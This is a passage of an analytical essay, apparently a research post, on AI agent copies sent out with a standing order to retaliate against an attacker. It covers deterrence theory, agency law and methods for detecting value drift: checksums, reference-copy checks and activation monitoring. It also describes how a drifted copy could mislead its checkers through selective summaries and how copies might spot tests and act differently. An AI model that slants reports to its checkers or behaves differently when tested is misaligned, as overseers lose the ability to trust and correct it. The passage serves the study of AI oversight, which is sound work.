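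The four soldiers on Lubang already had different characters when they arrived, so Akatsu may have left because of his character rather than because he understood the order differently. Copies start with the same character, so they may all misread an order in the same way. If A decides that a peace treaty doesn't count, B and C may well decide the same, and the originator would then have no copy that breaks away as Akatsu did. Onoda's companions also talked to one another for years and strengthened each other's doubts, which separated copies cannot do.

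On the *Shenandoah*, Whittle and Lining disagreed about the newspapers, but only Waddell could decide what the ship would do. Three separated copies have no shared commander. If each can retaliate on its own, the copy that reads the order most aggressively will decide whether retaliation happens.

Unlike Bulloch, an originator can test its order before sending the copies out. It can start a hundred more copies, present each with a scenario such as an owner's shutdown, a revolution, a peace treaty or a doubtful cancellation, and see what they do. If their answers differ or are all wrong, it can rewrite the order. But the test can include only changes the originator has thought of, and a copy that recognises it as a test may answer differently in the field.

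## Is retaliation by a changed copy still the originator's policy?

With the coordinator silent and its second channel dead, copy B put the probability of an attack at 88 percent, just below its 90 percent threshold, so it did not retaliate. A small change could have led it to retaliate, and not every such change would have been evidence of an attack. In each of the four histories below, B punishes X. Only X could have made the attack, so B has no doubt about whom to blame.

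B might find an extra clue that is three times as probable after an attack as without one. Its odds of an attack would rise from 720:99 to 2,160:99, a probability of 96 percent. B might instead find nothing new, but come to rate a mistaken retaliation as only four times as bad as an unanswered attack, where the originator rated it nine times as bad. That would lower its threshold for retaliating from 90 to 80 percent. In a third case, B might keep the originator's weighting but, without learning anything to justify the change, treat the loss of the second channel as twice as strong a sign of attack as before. Its probability of an attack would then be 94 percent. Finally, B might find the extra clue after the originator had withdrawn the order in a message that never arrived.

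| History | B's probability of an attack | B's threshold | Originator's probability, given B's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra clue | 96% | 90% | 96% |
| Lower threshold | 88% | 80% | 88% |
| Overrated signal | 94% | 90% | 88% |
| Unheard withdrawal | 96% | 90% | 96%, but the order no longer stands |

Anyone watching X sees the same strike in every case, but whether the strike carried out the originator's policy depends on what led to it and on what counts as a policy.

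### A rule chosen in advance

Economists who study organisations can treat a policy as a set of decision rules, one for each member of a team, so A can strike while B waits without either abandoning the policy. Radner (2018), who developed team theory with Jacob Marschak, defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different things and may have different information. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, states the general problem as choosing all the members' rules together, in advance, so that the expected outcome is as good as possible. No rule may require information that the member will not have.

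In Arrow's example, several managers each control one resource and know only how much of their own they have. A joint product needs equal amounts of every resource, so anything a manager contributes beyond the smallest contribution goes to waste. Each resource also has another, less valuable use. Arrow proves that under the best rule, every manager contributes up to the same ceiling and puts the rest to the other use. If the ceiling is 60, a manager with 100 units contributes 60 and a manager with 40 contributes all 40. Twenty units go to waste even though both managers followed the rule, because neither could see the other's stock.

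The standing instruction works in the same way. A and B act differently because their logs differ, but both are carrying out the policy. A copy that punishes an innocent party is also carrying out the policy if the rule required it to strike given its log.

The best rule for each copy can change when the originator chooses all the copies' rules together. Suppose A, B and C can each punish X, and a second strike would add no benefit or harm. B's decision then matters only when A and C both hold back. Suppose A and C would each independently hold back half the time after a real attack and 99 percent of the time otherwise. If both hold back, the odds that X attacked fall to about a quarter of what they were. B may be 96 percent confident that X attacked, but in the cases where its choice matters, the probability is only about 85 percent. The best joint rule would have B wait. An originator that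 gave each copy the threshold it would have given a single copy would therefore get more mistaken strikes than it intended. In the four histories, the originator is assumed to have allowed for this when it settled on 90 percent.

The computer engineer Wei Dai applied a similar idea to a single agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that introduced what people now call *updateless decision theory*. McAllister (2011) describes the procedure in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Before any input arrives, the agent works out the expected value of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and picks the best one. When an input comes, the agent gives the output that the mapping assigns, without reconsidering what would be best now.

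Choosing a mapping from observations to actions usually leads to the same behaviour as updating on each observation by Bayes' rule and then choosing an action. Dai shows that an agent predicting the colours of balls drawn from an urn would make the same predictions either way. The difference matters when somebody else reacts to the mapping itself. In one of Dai's examples, an agent has $100 and a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, someone asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, the agent receives $10,000, but only if a reliable predictor judges that it would have paid after heads. An agent whose rule is to pay ends up with $5,050 on average and one whose rule is to refuse ends up with $100, even though paying once the coin has landed heads only loses the agent money.

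A policy of retaliating often reduces expected damage, even though the retaliation itself adds to it. Suppose an attack would do 100 units of damage to the originator and has a 10 percent chance of happening if there is no threat. A believable threat to retaliate cuts the chance to 1 percent, but carrying it out would do the originator another 50 units of damage. The expected damage is 10 without the threat and 1.5 with it. If the attack happens anyway, retaliating only adds 50 to the damage, but an updateless agent still retaliates because it follows the policy that was best before the attack.

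A commenter on Dai's post suggests that an AI follow the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". The AI would imagine a table in which its creator had listed the best output for every possible input, and look up its own case. One objection in the thread is that people cannot state everything they care about, so no creator could write such a table. An originator's policy is only a few sentences long, so a copy has to work out the missing entries itself.

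### Would the originator have made the same choice?

The most direct test is to ask what the originator would do if it saw B's log. If B struck because of the extra clue, the originator would strike too, so B passes. If B struck because of a lower threshold or an overrated signal, the originator would wait, because the log supports only 88 percent confidence. By the originator's weighting, striking at 88 percent has an expected loss of 1.09 (nine times the roughly 12 percent chance of error), compared with 0.88 for waiting.

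The difference is small because B was already close to the threshold. The lower threshold does more harm in future cases, because B will now strike whenever a log leads it to estimate a probability between 80 and 90 percent. If its estimates are well calibrated, 10 to 20 percent of those additional strikes will be mistakes.

A copy can pass this test even after its values have drifted. Suppose B has adopted the lower threshold and then finds the extra clue. At 96 percent it strikes, as the originator would, so this strike is still one the policy required.

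Even an unchanged B with the extra clue may have to hold back if it allows for a withdrawal it has not heard about, as C did earlier. Its 96 percent then clears the threshold only if the chance of a withdrawal is below about 6 percent. If the originator has a 2 percent chance of withdrawing the order each year, the chance of a withdrawal reaches that limit after about three years.

### Did the order cause the strike?

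B's act could match the originator's choice by coincidence. Suppose B had stopped caring about the order and struck X to get at X's power supply. If the originator would also have struck given the same log, B's act would match the policy, but B would not have been carrying it out. B carries out the policy only if the order causes the act in the right way.

The philosopher Donald Davidson explained the second condition in the 1970s with a story about a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen, and the man falls. The climber's wish caused the result he wanted, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Davidson despaired of spelling out how a wish must cause an act for the act to be intentional.

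One common fix is to require that the act depend on the order's content, so that a copy following the order would have behaved differently if the originator had written a different threshold. B with the extra clue would have waited if the order had required 97 percent. B with the overrated signal, at 94 percent, would have waited if the order had required 95. But B with the lower threshold would have struck at 88 percent whether the order required 90, 95 or 99, because it had substituted its own figure.

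The causal test therefore distinguishes two histories that the originator's own choice does not. The copy that overrates the signal is trying to obey the order but misjudges the world, like a lookout who mistakes a fishing boat for a warship. The copy with the lower threshold has stopped obeying part of the order. An originator might reasonably say that the first copy was carrying out its policy badly and the second was following a different policy.

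Suppose B came to overrate the signal because it had reread its order to retaliate so often that it began to mistake every fault for an attack. The order would then have caused the strike by making B misread the evidence, much as the climber's wish loosened his hands. B would still pass the sensitivity test, because it would still respond to a change in the stated threshold. A stricter test would also check whether the order had affected B's reading of the evidence, which nobody could find out from the strike alone.

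### Did B still have authority?

Under the American Law Institute's current summary of US agency law, an agent has authority to act for someone when it reasonably believes, from what that person has communicated, that they want it to act as it does. B with the extra clue has authority. B with the lower threshold does not, since the originator told it how to weigh mistakes. B with the overrated signal has authority only if its reading of the evidence was reasonable, which is doubtful because it doubled the signal's weight for no reason.

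B also had authority after the withdrawal because, like the crew of the *Shenandoah*, it had received no notice of it. In 1823, however, the US Supreme Court held that an ordinary power of attorney ends when the person who gave it dies, and on the traditional view it ended even if the agent had not heard of the death. Under the modern summary, the authority ends only once the agent has notice of the death.

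Neither rule suits an order to retaliate. Suppose the originator is a person working at the coordinator's site, where an attack would kill them. Under the older rule, their death would end B's authority just when the order was meant to take effect. Under the newer rule, B's authority would last until it had good reason to believe the originator was dead. But B needs much the same evidence before it may strike, so evidence that strengthens the case for retaliating also weakens B's authority to do it.

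People use wills to set out what should happen after they die. An executor's authority comes from the will and begins when its author dies, and a court can remove an executor who misuses it. A standing instruction would have to work more like a will than like a power of attorney, but there would be no court to remove a copy that misused its authority. The problem is less serious if the originator is a government, because the office outlasts the people who hold it, as long as someone is left to fill it.

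### Is B still the same agent?

Derek Parfit's work on personal identity gives a reason to doubt that B must still be the agent the originator sent in order to carry out the originator's policy. Parfit imagined surgeons dividing a person's brain and placing each half in a new body, so that two people wake with the same memories and character. Because they are two people, they cannot both be the original, and there is no reason to favour one over the other. Parfit concluded that what matters is the degree to which a later person's memories, intentions and character connect with the earlier person's, rather than whether they are the same person.

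Copying an AI agent divides it in much the same way. If only the very same agent could carry out the policy, at most one of A, B and C could do so, even on the first day. If a strong enough connection is sufficient, B qualifies in all four histories because it has kept nearly everything. Even B with the lower threshold qualifies, although its one small change made it strike.

There is also disagreement about what the agent is. *The Pando Problem* considers a single conversation, the weights, a family of models and a character as possible answers. It suggests developers could probably reproduce one AI character on different weights by further training. *AI identity is not tied to its model* argues that current agents identify more with their context than with their weights. Its main example is Pith, an agent on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post messages. Pith moved from one company's model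 to another's and described the change as "waking up in a different body".

A reader objected in the comments that models in such settings go along with whatever they think the user wants, so context changes which actions seem useful to a model, but not its values. He reported that a Claude model refused to help plan a genocide even after a long conversation that led up to it. The author replied that context could still lead two instances to promote different religions, which might be enough to bring them into conflict. The author also expected context to have more influence as it got longer and if models began to learn continually. The reader expected better models to resist that influence more, but said this might change if models could update their weights as they worked.

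If an agent is its weights, B is the same agent in all four histories, as long as its weights stay frozen. If an agent is its context, B became a different agent soon after separation in all four, including the one in which it did exactly what the originator wanted. Neither definition can be used to distinguish the strike the originator wanted from the others. A completely different model given the same order and log could also carry out the policy, as an executor carries out a stranger's will. At most, B being the same agent gives the originator a reason to expect it to carry out the policy faithfully.

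The other tests do distinguish the histories:

| History | Originator would choose the same | Order caused the strike in the right way | B had authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra clue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lower threshold | No | No | No |
| Overrated signal | No | Probably | Only if the reading was reasonable |
| Unheard withdrawal | At separation yes, now no | Yes | Yes |

### The originator then, or the originator now

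In the last history, the originator would have wanted the strike when the copies separated, but does not want it now. One clear reason to follow its earlier wishes is that the copies know what they were. It also sent the copies out knowing that it might change its mind when they were out of reach. But the present originator has to live with the consequences, and it is odd to call a policy the originator's when the originator can no longer revise it.

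An originator can let its later self change the policy by telling its copies to obey any genuine cancellation. It then accepts that a cancellation lost in transit will have no effect. On that view, B followed the whole policy, including the rule for changing it, and the failure was in the communication link. The strike still went against what the originator now wants, so the originator may owe X an apology even though the strike was its policy.

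In a later version of updateless theory, an agent returns to what it knew at some earlier time, looks briefly for the rule that seems best from there, and applies that rule to what it knows now. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that the agent uses its earlier self's knowledge but its present self's values. An earlier self that does not yet know who or where it is could hardly know what it cares about. Ngo first proposed that the earlier self should choose both a rule for acting and a method for learning values. He then decided that the agent must also go back to its earlier preferences, including those about how its values should change.

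If B, which has the lower threshold, reasons from what the originator knew but still rates a mistaken strike as four times as bad as a missed one, it will find that the best rule is to strike above 80 percent. It will conclude that it did what the policy required. If it also returns to the originator's ratio of nine, the threshold rises to 90 percent, and it will find that it should have waited.

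Martín Soto replied that an agent can treat its values as unknown, and its method of learning them as one more source of observations. Ordinary updateless theory then works unchanged. But Soto thought this was a good model only for agents with settled values, since real agents build up their values while their concepts are also changing. He also warned that such an agent might give up a great deal for the sake of values it might have had.

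Ngo gives the example of an agent that wants paperclips in a world where lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard. A lollipop-maker says it would have handed over all its resources if the world had been the other way round, and asks the agent to do the same now. Updateless theory recommends agreeing. Ngo thought that acceptable in this case, but he did not think an agent should agree to every such deal.

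Vladimir Nesov defended the original idea, pointing out that it assumed fixed preferences, separate from knowledge. He described going back to an earlier self as a way to preserve that self's preferences, so an agent whose present preferences differ should treat the difference as a bug. For B, this means ignoring the ratio of four.

Nesov's answer suits an originator whose copy has changed for no good reason. It works less well if B changed because it learned, for example, that the place the penalty would hit had stood empty for years. A mistaken strike would then do less harm than the originator feared, and the originator might lower the ratio too if it knew this. Ngo's version allows for such cases, because the originator can have preferences about which changes in its copies to accept. The originator would have to state those preferences in the standing instruction, perhaps by letting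 a copy revise the ratio only for reasons it can record.

Nesov also argued that an agent should go back only a modest way, because if everyone tries to commit earlier than everyone else, they all end up bound by decisions they made in ignorance. Separation is a natural place to stop, since it is the last time the copies and the originator had the same information. Ngo compared a commitment to a part of the agent that keeps its vote but no longer learns. A reference copy doesn't learn either, so it will vote badly wherever the world has changed since it was stored.

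### Carrying out a threat that has failed

The four histories rest on the assumption that a faithful copy should retaliate once it is sure enough. Many philosophers have doubted this. In the example with the 10 percent chance of attack, the threat was well worth making, but carrying it out after the attack brings a loss of 50 and repairs nothing.

*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate, because its rival would detect a bluff. The nation knows that retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and be wrong. Kavka argues that it would be right to form the intention, because it will very probably prevent a catastrophe, but wrong to act on it. This contradicts the common belief that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Anthony Kenny relied on that belief to condemn nuclear deterrence.

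Kavka also concludes that a rational and good person cannot form the intention to retaliate, because rationally intending something requires seeing sufficient reason to do it. Such a person may therefore have a duty to become worse, for example by undergoing a process that leaves them willing to take revenge. Kavka distinguishes deliberately risking a killing, as a driver does when speeding a patient to hospital, from risking a deliberate killing, as a mild young man does when joining a violent gang. A person who sets out to become vengeful takes the second kind of risk, and so does an originator that sends out copies knowing that their values may drift.

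A defender can also hand control of the punishment to someone else. Kavka mentions people with a strong desire to punish, machines that retaliate automatically, and the defender's own altered future self. If the originator is an AI, a copy can be both a machine and a kind of future self. The originator could do what Kavka describes by giving the copy vengeful values and leaving its own unchanged, but then the copy would become worse instead of the originator.

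The same-choice test is ambiguous for such a copy, because the originator built the copy to do something the originator itself would refuse to do. If the originator had to choose an act given the copy's log, it would hold back, and the copy would fail the test. If it instead chose a rule in advance for logs of that kind, it would choose retaliation, and the copy would pass. Only the second version makes sense for a threat, because the originator still adopted the deterrent policy, even if it would rather abandon it when the threat is defied.

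David Gauthier at first defended acting on such a rule. As Parfit (2001) summarises his view, a disposition is rational if having it can be expected to benefit the agent most, and an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. David Lewis rejected this in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). He agreed that forming the intention to retaliate could be right, but he judged the retaliation separately, as a different act on a different day, and saw no inconsistency in approving of the intention while condemning the act.

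Lewis also considered the reply that an intention involves a desire, so anyone who has formed the intention to retaliate has a reason to act on it. He answered that retaliating would satisfy one implanted desire without serving the agent's desires as a whole. The same could be true of a copy whose only reason to retaliate is an instruction that conflicts with everything it learned in training.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew much of his earlier defence. He now held that an agent should honour a commitment only if doing so leaves it better off than it would have expected to be without the commitment. A farmer who promises to help a neighbour in return for help with his own harvest passes this test, since he has had the neighbour's help. Carrying out a threat that has failed normally does not pass. In the example, an originator that retaliates loses 150. Without the threat,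 it would have expected to lose 10, and would have lost only 100 even if attacked.

Gauthier accepts that carrying out a threat can be rational when the threat belongs to a general policy. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose money on one retaliation and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. If an originator's standing threat had already prevented ten attacks, each of which would have caused a loss of 100, the originator would still be well ahead after losing 50 to carry it out. But Gauthier rules out what he calls apocalyptic threats, where carrying out the threat would lose more than the whole policy could ever gain. He mentions that a change in an agent's values might be a good reason to change its mind, but leaves the subject for another occasion. His account therefore doesn't settle the case of B with the lower threshold.

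Lewis thought that real nuclear deterrence avoided the paradox because no commander could know that retaliation would be useless. After an attack, he would not know how much of his country was left, what the enemy still had, or whether a counterattack might stop the war. Lewis thought the right intention was to counterattack only if it was right to do so, and only as much as was right. He believed this would frighten an enemy enough.

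A separated copy would know even less than Lewis's commander, so his argument from ignorance applies to it more strongly. But his solution depends on the retaliator's judgment of what is right, which value drift changes. Lewis said that retaliators with wicked intentions should lose their posts at once, but nobody can remove a separated copy.

David Rodin, a philosopher at Oxford, argued against retaliation when the BBC asked him to draft his own letter of last resort for the commander of a British nuclear submarine. In the letter, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Dr David Rodin joins discussion on the Letter of Last Resort*, he reasons that anyone reading it must know that deterrence has failed, so retaliation would only cause suffering. He orders the commander to make the warheads unusable by dropping them into the sea.

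A letter like Rodin's need not weaken deterrence as long as it stays sealed, because deterrence depends only on what the attacker believes. Secrecy would be harder to keep with AI copies, because every copy carries the order to hold back, and an enemy that captures one may be able to read it. If each of ten copies has an independent 5 percent chance of capture, the chance that the enemy captures at least one is about 40 percent. Drift could also lead a copy to retaliate despite the order.

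### Does the adversary care why a copy retaliates?

Before an attack, X should care only about how likely it is to be punished if it attacks and if it does not. The difference between these two chances deters X. The economist Thomas Schelling made the same point with the example of a gunman, whose order to stop or be shot works only if stopping is safe. Every threat therefore needs an assurance that the target won't be punished if it complies. The cause of a copy's retaliation matters to X because it affects the two chances differently.

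Suppose B regains contact and goes back on watch with its lower threshold because nobody has noticed the change. It begins each week with a 1 percent probability of attack in mind, and strikes as soon as both channels fail. An unchanged B would wait for the extra clue, which, say, appears after 60 percent of attacks and in 20 percent of harmless weeks. In the week after an attack, the probability of a strike would be 43 percent for the unchanged B and 72 percent for the changed one. In a harmless week the figures are 0.02 and 0.1 percent, which become 10 and 41 percent over ten harmless years.

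X would therefore have more to fear from the changed copy if it attacked this week, but ten years of good behaviour might not keep X safe. The table extends the example to three copies whose instruments fail independently, where one copy either has the lower threshold or no longer strikes at all.

| Copies | X punished in the week after attacking | X punished within ten years without attacking | Difference |
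|---|---|---|---|
| Three unchanged | 82% | 27% | 55 points |
| One eager, two unchanged | 91% | 52% | 39 points |
| One that never strikes, two unchanged | 68% | 19% | 49 points |

If the penalty would be a loss of 100 for X, X has reason to attack three unchanged copies only for a prize worth more than 55. Drift that makes a copy passive lowers that threshold to 49. Drift that makes a copy eager weakens deterrence more, lowering the threshold to 39, even though it makes punishment after an attack more likely. These figures depend on the copies' mistakes being independent, and they leave out everything else that might restrain X.

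X may not know which way the copies have drifted. Lewis thought that such uncertainty helps the defender, because an enemy cannot rule out that an angry country will retaliate more harshly than the country had planned. This is a good argument about what happens after an attack, but the same kind of uncertainty also makes X less sure of being safe if it does nothing, so X may try to destroy the copies first.

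Drift also limits what the originator can sincerely promise. Gauthier points out that nobody can sincerely give an assurance without believing that they will keep it. An originator that thinks there is a 52 percent chance of a mistaken strike within ten years cannot sincerely promise X that X will be safe if it holds back. The originator could offer compensation, which might restore some of X's reasons to hold back.

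X might steal a copy and run it through imagined attacks to learn how the copies behave. If the copies never changed, this could even help deterrence, since X would learn that they carry out their threats and keep their promises. But a copy stolen at separation shows only how the others would have acted then.

After a strike, the cause also affects how X responds. X may see an act of war if B acted on the originator's policy, but something closer to an accident if B had drifted, in which case it may respond more mildly or demand payment. The originator can still be responsible for a strike that fails the tests of policy. Courts often make employers pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even when the employees disobeyed instructions. An originator that armed a copy, knew it might drift and had no way to recall it has little claim to more lenient treatment than an employer.

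The originator also has a motive to blame drift for a strike it wanted. X has seen only the strike, so it cannot tell the four histories apart, and the originator may not be able to either if it cannot read B's log. Each will have to estimate how likely it is that the copy had changed and decide how to respond on that basis.

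## How can drift be detected and corrected?

An originator can tell more easily than X whether B has changed if it can read B's log, or if it gave B a way to check itself before sending it out. The easiest check is whether B's files are intact. A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and a good one almost certainly changes if even one digit of the file does. If B's weights and standing instruction still give the checksums that the originator recorded on the day of copying, they are the same files.

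Error correction can also repair damage. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes the simplest method, which is to store several copies of the data and use the majority value for each digit. If each digit has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption in each copy, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time and a majority of five about 0.001 percent. Computation can be protected in the same way if several machines perform each part and pass on the most common result. The method fails when one event damages every copy at once, so the copies should be kept in different places.

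B's files would pass these checks in all four histories in which it struck X, because its weights and its order never changed. The lower threshold came from B's notes, which are supposed to change, so a checksum doesn't help there. Finnveden and colleagues make the same point about any AI that learns. Error correction ensures that the program runs correctly, but the AI's values can still change as it learns.

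### Three signs of drift

*AGI and Lock-in* examines whether advanced AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years. It assumes AI that matches people at every task, and an institution willing to spend heavily on stability. Such an institution could store an AI system that understands its goal well, and start a fresh reference copy whenever a hard question came up. That copy could not have drifted beforehand, so only the information it needed to answer the question could make it drift.

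That information may be extensive, and a mind that has absorbed it may judge differently for good reasons. Finnveden and colleagues give three grounds for suspecting that a better-informed version has drifted and not merely learned:

1. Its aims contradict the original values, and the original values are so clear that any sensible listener would notice.
2. A short and accurate account of its aims or reasoning would convince a less-informed version that it had broken a rule the less-informed version never wanted broken.
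3. Its judgement depends on something that it agrees should not matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

Less-informed copies can supervise and question better-informed ones. Other AI systems can search for accurate summaries that would make a less-informed copy object. Before an important decision, the institution can start many reference copies and give each the same evidence in a different order. By Bayes' rule, the order should not affect the answer, so if it does, at least some of the copies have made a mistake. If the copies still can't agree, a cautious institution picks an option that is certain not to be catastrophic, even if it may not be the best.

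### Putting B through the check

A separated copy cannot reach a reference copy that only the coordinator holds. Suppose instead that B left with a stored image of itself, and that a simple program B cannot alter controls its weapons. B has lost both channels, puts the probability of an attack at 88 percent, and now rates a mistaken strike as only four times as bad as an unanswered attack. When B tries to strike, the check runs as follows.

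1. The program compares the image and the standing instruction with their checksums. Both match.
2. It starts six reference copies from the image. Each reads the instruction and the facts in B's log, in a different order.
3. Each copy answers three questions: how probable is an attack, how sure does the order require you to be, and should you strike? Their probabilities range from 86 to 89 percent, and they all answer "90 percent" and "no".
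4. B answers the same questions with 88 percent, 80 percent and "yes".
5. The reference copies ask B why it uses 80 percent, and search the log for anything that would justify the change. They find nothing.
6. The program blocks the strike.

Asking for the probability and the threshold separately shows which one has changed. B agrees with the reference copies about the evidence but disagrees about how bad a mistake would be, which is value drift. It shows the first sign, because the originator put the ratio of nine in writing. If B had instead given too much weight to the loss of the second channel, it would have answered with a probability of 94 percent and a threshold of 90 percent, and the reference copies would have asked for the records behind its higher probability. Good records would have brought them up to 94 percent too, and any remaining gap would have been inference drift.

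The order test needs a control because, as Smolin and Wilder found, a model's estimates vary even when the facts stay the same. The program should run each order several times and attribute a difference to order only if answers differ more between orders than between runs of the same order.

### How the check can go wrong

B may write the summary that the reference copies read. Suppose B has been through a power cut that stopped both channels at once, so the right probability is closer to 40 percent than 88. If the summary lists the two lost channels but omits the earlier power cut, it contains nothing false, but every reference copy that reads it will be too confident.

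In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) measured how much such omissions matter. They gave a language model notes on a group discussion and had it decide from the notes alone. By design, the facts everyone knew pointed to the wrong answer, and the facts that pointed to the right one were scattered across the group. The small model Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 91 percent of the time from notes of the scattered facts and 6 percent from notes of the common ones.

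B could mislead others without intending to. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* that reasoning models tend to share the evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it. Engineers at Anthropic report that agents confidently praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. It would be safer to give the reference copies raw readings from a recorder that B can't edit.

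A year of raw readings may be too much for reference copies to take in, though. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave one agent a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries and told another which entry mattered. When Qwen3.5-27B received the whole table, it answered correctly in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when it had eight times as much room to reason. It also got all 25 right when the agent with the question asked first and the other sent only what was needed. Reference copies might therefore do better to query the log than to read all of it. But they have to know what to ask, and a copy that has never been through a power cut may not ask about one.

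Reading the log can also make the reader drift. Menon and colleagues found that several models carried on drifting after taking over a drifted agent's record. A copy that only judges the record, rather than continuing the agent's work, may be less affected. Still, the program should withhold B's reasoning until the reference copies have given their own answers. Finnveden and colleagues accept that testers may drift when they see the same material. If even a few testers stay unaffected, they can raise the alarm and the institution can reset everyone else, but this does not help if the material persuades all of them.

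They also suggest watching a model's internal activity, so that a supervisor can see that its goals have changed without being exposed to the argument that changed them. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built a limited form of this in *The Assistant Axis*, which maps the patterns of activity that correspond to different characters a model can play. According to Anthropic, monitoring one direction in that map shows when an open-weight model starts to slip out of its usual helpful character, and limiting activity along that direction keeps it in character. This might not detect the change in B, which could remain a polite and helpful assistant while its ratio fell from nine to four.

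The reference copies also share B's weights, so if training left the model inclined to interpret any long silence as a disaster, all six will give the silence too much weight, whatever order they read about it in. The check compares B with its starting point, so it can detect a change but not a mistake that was there from the beginning. A different company's model could serve as an extra judge, although Chu and Shen cite research showing that errors are correlated across models too.

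### What a reset throws away

Once B has failed the check, the program could replace it with a fresh copy. Finnveden and colleagues propose resetting systems often, even those that have passed every check. A system that has run only briefly has had little time to drift, and its developers need to test it only on short inputs. For work that requires a long memory, they propose supervision by copies that know less about the task but can still stop a catastrophic action.

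A separated copy needs a long memory to do its work, so resetting it can cause the mistake the reset was meant to prevent. Suppose B has learned that the rate of harmless week-long silences is 15 percent, not the 5 percent the originator assumed. The silence then has a likelihood ratio of 6 instead of 18, and B's probability of an attack after losing both channels is 71 percent. A fresh copy without that knowledge would estimate 88 percent. If both then found the extra clue that is three times as probable after an attack, B would reach 88 percent and wait, while the fresh copy would reach 96 percent and strike.

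The fresh copy could read a handover note, a method developers already use. Anthropic describes resets in which a new agent picks up a long task from a note that has to contain enough for it to continue. It used them because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it neared its context limit, and summarising the context did not fix this. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses these resets as an example of a fix that can go out of date as models improve. For B, a handover note brings back the earlier problem of who writes the summary. It may be safest to carry over measurements, such as how often each link has failed, and leave out B's opinions about them.

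Reminding a copy of its goal is a milder remedy. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had smaller models play customers with a set goal. They compared each model's probabilities for its next words with those of GPT-4.1, which was given the original goal and the same conversation. The gap levelled off. Restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns narrowed the gap, which for one Llama model fell from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 on their scale. In some cases drift resumed later.

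These conversations lasted only about ten turns, and much of the gap must come from comparing two different models. The method would suit copies better, because a copy and its reference start with no gap. When Dongre and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with itself, the gap stayed below 0.05.

### One interpreter or many

Copies can keep the same values and still come to read the order differently, as A and C did over whether a site with wiped computers counted as "destroyed". Finnveden and colleagues compare letting each copy keep its own understanding of the goal with having one central source interpret the goal while every copy tries to do what that source would want.

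If an AI's goal is complex, it is probably better for its copies to rely on a central source of interpretation than for each to interpret the goal itself. The institution can then put a great deal of effort into getting one interpretation right. A supervisor need only check that a copy knows roughly what the central source would say and wants to act on it, which is easier than comparing two complicated sets of values. A copy that is unsure can ask. If the goal gives no clear answer, the central source can make a ruling that everybody follows, whereas separate interpreters might grow apart and come into conflict. The drawback is that everything depends on one source, so it could consist of several interpreters who settle their differences before anyone acts on the result.

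All of this requires a working link, and Finnveden and colleagues recommend centralisation only as far as communication allows. A, B and C could each carry a stored interpreter, but each interpreter would receive only its own copy's news, so the three would be separated again. A central interpreter is more useful before separation, when it can rule on as many doubtful cases as anyone can think of and give every copy the list. For cases not on the list, the cautious rule is to hold back, but an attacker who knew this would have a reason to make its attack unlike anything on the list.

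### When contact returns

When the link returns, it might be an enemy's, so the coordinator and the copies have to verify each other's signatures first. They should also suspend any strike that can wait.

The coordinator can then examine B in a way that nobody could examine Waddell, by duplicating it as it is now, memory included, and running the duplicates through invented cases. If a case sets the probability of an attack at 85 percent, an unchanged copy will hold back and B will strike. How B weighs evidence doesn't affect this result, because the case supplies the probability. In other cases, the duplicates can be given only raw evidence and asked to estimate the probability. Together, the two kinds of case separate changes in how B weighs evidence from changes in how it acts on a probability, which B's ordinary choices can hide.

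B may recognise the cases as tests. Finnveden and colleagues argue that testers at least as capable as the system they are testing can find the flaws that reveal a test. They concede that a system could behave well until it met an input no tester can produce, such as the factors of a very large number. Faking several years of history would also take a lot of work, but the duplicates already have B's real history.

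The copies also have to combine what they know, and exchanging conclusions can go badly wrong. After the week's silence, A, B and C put the odds of an attack at 18 to 99, 720 to 99 and 3 to 99. If the coordinator treated these as three independent reports, it would multiply the ratios:

18 × 720 × 3 = 38,880.

Odds of 38,880 to 99 correspond to a probability above 99 percent, well past the threshold. But all three figures include the same silence, so its ratio of 18 is counted three times. Counting it once gives odds of 120 to 99, or 55 percent, which is what the copies would get by pooling their logs.

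In Chu and Shen's general correction, the coordinator multiplies the copies' posterior odds, then divides by the odds that the shared evidence alone supports, once for every copy after the first. Here that means dividing twice by 18 to 99, which again gives 120 to 99. The correction works only if the coordinator knows which evidence the copies shared and the rest is independent. The coordinator could learn what the copies shared from the logs, but not from a bare probability.

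Even perfect correction can't recover information that a probability leaves out. In one of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and another knew what the warehouse had sent. Combining the agents' probabilities that the two matched gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60.

Sharing raw data also lets one agent catch another's mistake. In an example from *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), an agent reported that a word did not occur in its list, but sent the list as well. A teammate counted two occurrences, and the group reached the right total. Another team repeated its counts without sharing the lists and got the total wrong.

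A merged log can still mislead if it shows how many copies reported each fact. The models that Imel and colleagues tested gave extra weight to a fact if the notes credited it to several agents, even though those agents had all received the same fact. Removing or shuffling the credits raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points in the tasks where the shared facts were misleading. Credits matter when copies observe something independently, since two instruments that register the same explosion are better evidence than one. The log should therefore give the original source of each fact and leave out how many copies have repeated it.

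### Can language models pool what they know?

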